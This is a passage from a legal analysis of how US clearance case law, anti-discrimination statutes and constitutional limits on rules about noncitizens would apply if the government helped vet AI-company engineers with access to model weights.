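*Egan* concerned an administrative board, but the Ninth Circuit extended its reasoning to the courts in *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990). It applied the same rule to Title VII in *Brazil v. Department of the Navy* (1995). Brazil, a civilian who worked on a Navy ship, alleged that the captain had recommended revoking his clearance because of his race. He argued that a court had to decide only whether the Navy's stated reasons were the real ones, not whether they were good. The judges replied that they could not separate the two questions, because a weak reason is more likely to look like a pretext.

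An engineer who believes the Defense Department refused her a clearance because she was born in China therefore has little chance of winning a Title VII case against the department. Her position is less clear if she alleges a constitutional violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls the reviewability of such claims a "recurring source of confusion".

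The D.C. Circuit has read *Egan* more narrowly. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), it held that *Egan*'s bar on judicial review covers decisions by trained security staff, but not reports that colleagues know to be false and make for a discriminatory or retaliatory reason.

### Suing the contractor

An employee can sue a private employer over its response to the government's clearance decision without challenging the decision itself. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's *Zeinali v. Raytheon Company* (2011). Raytheon, a defense contractor, hired Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, in November 2002 on condition that he obtain a secret clearance. He did unclassified work while he waited. The Defense Department refused the clearance in September 2006, and Raytheon fired him six weeks later.

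Zeinali sued under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. He argued that Raytheon did not really require a clearance, because it had kept two engineers who had lost theirs, one for national security reasons and the other for financial ones. Neither was Iranian or Middle Eastern, and both had stayed for at least four years. Zeinali did not claim that the Defense Department had treated him unfairly.

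Raytheon argued that *Egan* barred any case in which a clearance denial was central to the defense. The court rejected this argument because it would have made contractors almost immune from suit whenever an employee lost a clearance. A jury would only have to examine how Raytheon treated its engineers to decide the case. Raytheon also argued that losing a clearance differs from never getting one, but gave no evidence that the difference mattered. The judges let the claim go forward, though they suspected that Raytheon would have won if it had applied its requirement to everyone.

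An AI developer with a classified contract could make the same mistake. If it moves a US-born engineer to commercial work after the government revokes his clearance, it should offer a similar move to an Iranian-born engineer in the same situation.

The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (April 2026). Battelle runs the Idaho National Laboratory for the Energy Department. Roman Gonzales, a guard there, took prescribed opiates for a back injury, and the company had long known this. In 2018 Battelle revoked the medical certification that federal rules require for guards, and in January 2019 it dismissed him. A jury found for Gonzales on two disability claims. Battelle argued on appeal that courts could not review its decision because protecting nuclear sites is a matter of national security.

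The court upheld the verdict. It held that *Egan* covers predictions about whether someone will disclose sensitive information, while the medical rules concern whether a guard can do the job. Battelle had also suspended Gonzales from a separate reliability program that requires a top-level clearance. *Egan* did not protect that decision either, because only the Energy Department could make it final and Battelle had never asked the department to do so.

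A company can sometimes share the government's protection from judicial review. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), the Tenth Circuit refused to review Boeing's decision to keep an employee out of the area where it was building Air Force One. The Air Force had set the criteria for access and had delegated limited authority over it to Boeing by contract. A developer that vets its commercial staff on its own initiative has no such authority from the government.

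### *NASA v. Nelson*

The government can also require checks on contract staff who do not need clearances. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs the staff. Many had joined without a government background check. The Commerce Department later required one for contract employees with long-term access to federal facilities, following a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. One form asked employees about recent drug use, and another asked their references for adverse information. Some employees sued, including scientists, engineers and administrative staff, according to the privacy organization EPIC.

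In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that background-check questions violated a constitutional right to keep personal information private. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that such a right exists, and ruled for the government. Justice Alito wrote that an agency may ask reasonable questions in an employment check and need not prove that each one is necessary or that it chose the least intrusive method. The Court relied on the government's interests as employer and proprietor, and on the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies disclose personal records.

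The decision gives only limited support for vetting at an AI company. FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* describes a background check tied to access to federal facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic train commercial models on private premises, so a government that ordered checks there would be acting as a regulator, and *Nelson* does not establish how much freedom it would have in that role. The questions in *Nelson* were also mild, and nobody asked the laboratory's staff to list their relatives abroad.

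According to Ogletree Deakins (2011), the Court in *Nelson* relied partly on the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure, but the act governs federal agencies and generally protects only citizens and permanent residents. If an agency collected the same information about an engineer on an H-1B visa, she would ordinarily lack one of the two protections the Court relied on. *Nelson* also concerned only the federal Constitution, so a private employer in California must still respect the state's constitutional right to privacy.

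### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. Section 4(c) gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with sharing intelligence about threats and improving security at data centers.

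The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the help is voluntary. A developer can decline it, and an agency can offer intelligence about threats without offering to vet anyone. The memorandum does not specify which employees an agency would vet, what criteria it would use or whether a rejected person could respond. It also does not make anyone eligible for a clearance.

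Agencies must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law", so they need a legal basis to search any record or share any result. Under the Privacy Act, for example, an agency generally cannot disclose its records about a citizen without her written consent or a published notice that permits the disclosure. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and it does not exempt companies from Title VII, Section 1324b or state law.

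The deadline was October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require agencies to publish the agreements or name the companies, so a partnership could begin without job applicants knowing.

### When the government only makes a recommendation

Just Security suggests that the government could keep counterintelligence information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. For example, a developer might ask an agency to vet 60 engineers who can copy its model weights. The agency would check its files, including intelligence that no private investigator could see, and might recommend, without explaining why, that three of the engineers not have access.

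This would avoid many of the problems with background reports. A federal agency that gave free advice would probably not be a reporting agency under the FCRA or ICRAA, so the developer would have no report to hand over.

But the developer still decides whom to submit for vetting. If it submitted only its Chinese-born engineers, those engineers could sue for disparate treatment even if the agency assessed each of them fairly, so it should submit everyone with the same access. The developer also decides what to tell the agency. If a manager knowingly passed on a false rumor about an engineer because of her ancestry, the agency's involvement would be a poor defense, since *Egan* doesn't protect even the government's own employees when they do this.

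Finally, the developer decides what to do with the answer. If it removed the Iranian-born engineer from the project and let the other two keep their access, she could make the same argument Zeinali made. The developer would need a real difference between her and the other two, for instance that they had agreed to have a second person approve any copying.

A developer that followed all three recommendations would be in a much better position. An engineer who alleges intentional discrimination must show why the company acted, and honest reliance on an agency's advice is a plausible explanation unrelated to her ancestry. That explanation would be less plausible if the developer knew that the agency objected to everyone born in China. If the agency advised against all permanent residents, a developer that rejected them on that advice would probably violate Section 1324b, because nothing required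 it to follow the advice.

A disparate impact claim is harder for the developer to defend against. The developer would have to prove that its reliance on the recommendations was job-related and necessary, but it might not know what the agency had measured. The Ninth Circuit's *10.16 Civil Rights—Title VII—Defense—Bona Fide Occupational Qualification*, a commentary for judges instructing juries, offers some help. It cites a case that lets an employer defend a requirement by pointing to a government safety standard that does not strictly apply. The standard in that case was a published hearing test for drivers, which both sides could examine, whereas a judge would have much less information about a secret assessment.

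The government might end such a lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against a private company accused of helping the CIA transport prisoners, because litigating the case would have created an unjustifiable risk of revealing state secrets. An engineer's suit could be dismissed for the same reason, without any court deciding whether the recommendation was discriminatory.

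It is uncertain whether *Egan* would protect the recommendation itself. The government could argue that trained officials had made the kind of prediction the Supreme Court meant to protect. The engineer could answer that model weights are not ordinarily classified, and that the Sixth Circuit held in *Hale v. Johnson* (2016) that *Egan* concerns access to national security information, not national security in general. The Ninth Circuit in *Gonzales* also described the protected decisions as ones that Congress had "vested in those agencies", and a memorandum about voluntary partnerships is not an act of Congress. The engineer's argument seems stronger, though no court has considered a program like this one.

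### What the engineer can contest

She would have fewer rights against the agency than someone who applies for a clearance. Before Egan lost his job, the Navy told him its reasons, let him inspect the evidence and respond, and gave him a written decision that he could appeal. The memorandum guarantees none of this to someone an agency advises a company not to trust.

Suing the agency would also be difficult. Courts usually review only final agency decisions that have legal consequences, and the government would say that it had only given advice. If she claimed that it had damaged her reputation, the government could cite *Paul v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that harm to reputation alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process. Her best precedent may be *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an executive at a defense contractor, lost his clearance and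 then his job because of statements by people he never had the chance to question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorized the Defense Department to use such a procedure. The following year, President Eisenhower created a hearing system for contractors' employees.

The engineer could argue that the 2026 memorandum does not clearly authorize secret evidence either. The government would reply that, unlike Greene, she does not need its permission to do her job. That difference matters, but it would matter less if every leading developer followed the same recommendations, because she would then have almost nowhere else to work on frontier models.

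Agencies and developers could prevent some of this through their agreements. An agency could give the engineer an unclassified summary, let her correct mistakes and have a second official reconsider the recommendation. It could do so without naming its sources.

### A voluntary program and a legal mandate

A developer that joins a voluntary program cannot use the exceptions for legally required discrimination, because it could have refused to join. A mandate would let the developer use them, but only for discrimination that the mandate's wording requires.

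| What the government does | Exception in Section 1324b | National security exception in Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Offers voluntary vetting | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Requires a clearance for a position under a classified contract | Applies to that position | Applies to someone who does not get the clearance |
| Requires everyone who can copy weights to pass a federal security check | Applies only if the rule itself restricts people by citizenship status | Probably applies to someone who fails, if a statute or executive order created the program |
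| Bars all noncitizens from copying weights | Applies to those jobs | Seldom needed, because Title VII does not forbid discrimination by alienage alone |

The third kind of rule already exists in other industries. Workers who need unescorted access to secure areas of US ports must pass a threat assessment by the Transportation Security Administration, even if they work for a private company and never see classified information. Permanent residents, refugees, asylees and some visa holders can qualify. Applicants who fail can appeal and, in some cases, ask for a waiver. A similar program for people who can copy model weights would give developers a firm legal basis for excluding those who fail and give employees a procedure that the recommendation model lacks.

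Such a program would probably need a statute, or a regulation based on one. A President can attach security conditions to government contracts, but generally cannot order private companies to vet staff who do commercial work without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A valid federal mandate would also override conflicting state laws, whereas a developer that accepts voluntary help must still obey those laws.

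### Constitutional limits on rules about noncitizens

The Constitution restricts what the government itself may require. In 1970, five Chinese residents of San Francisco challenged a Civil Service Commission rule that kept nearly all noncitizens out of federal jobs. One of them, Mow Sun Wong, had been an electrical engineer in China but could not work as a janitor in a federal building. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976). It held that the rule deprived permanent residents of liberty without due process by closing off a large part of the economy to them.

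The government had defended the rule as a bargaining chip in treaty negotiations and an incentive to become a citizen. The Court answered that the commission was responsible for neither. An agency that discriminates against noncitizens needs a reason within its own responsibilities, unless Congress or the President has expressly ordered the rule. The commission could have argued that a single rule was simpler to administer, but it had apparently never weighed that convenience against the loss of qualified workers. The justices accepted, however, that some sensitive jobs justify a citizenship requirement.

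On September 2, 1976, President Ford issued an executive order that again barred noncitizens from nearly all of the federal civil service. A district court upheld the order, and so did the Ninth Circuit in *Mow Sun Wong v. Campbell*.

In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), decided the same day as *Hampton*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied some Medicare coverage to noncitizens unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. The Court gave Congress wide freedom to treat noncitizens differently from citizens, and from one another, because immigration policy belongs to the elected branches.

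Together the cases suggest that a statute barring noncitizens from copying the most capable models' weights would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A BIS regulation might too, since preventing the transfer of sensitive technology is part of that agency's job. A Labor Department rule with the same purpose would be less likely to survive unless Congress or the President had ordered it. A rule excluding noncitizens from every job at an AI company would be harder for any agency to defend, because a receptionist who cannot access the weights poses little of the risk that would justify the rule.

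States have much less freedom to reserve jobs for citizens. In *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited permanent civil service jobs to citizens. States normally need a very strong justification for such rules. If California ordered developers to hire only citizens for security jobs, the order might fit the wording of Section 1324b's exception and still be unconstitutional.

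Naturalized citizens have the strongest protection. In *Schneider v. Rusk* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that took citizenship from naturalized Americans who lived for three years in their country of origin, partly because the statute assumed they were less loyal than other citizens. A federal rule that kept Chinese-born Americans away from model weights would rest on the same assumption. It would also discriminate by national origin among citizens, so the deference in *Mathews* would not apply.
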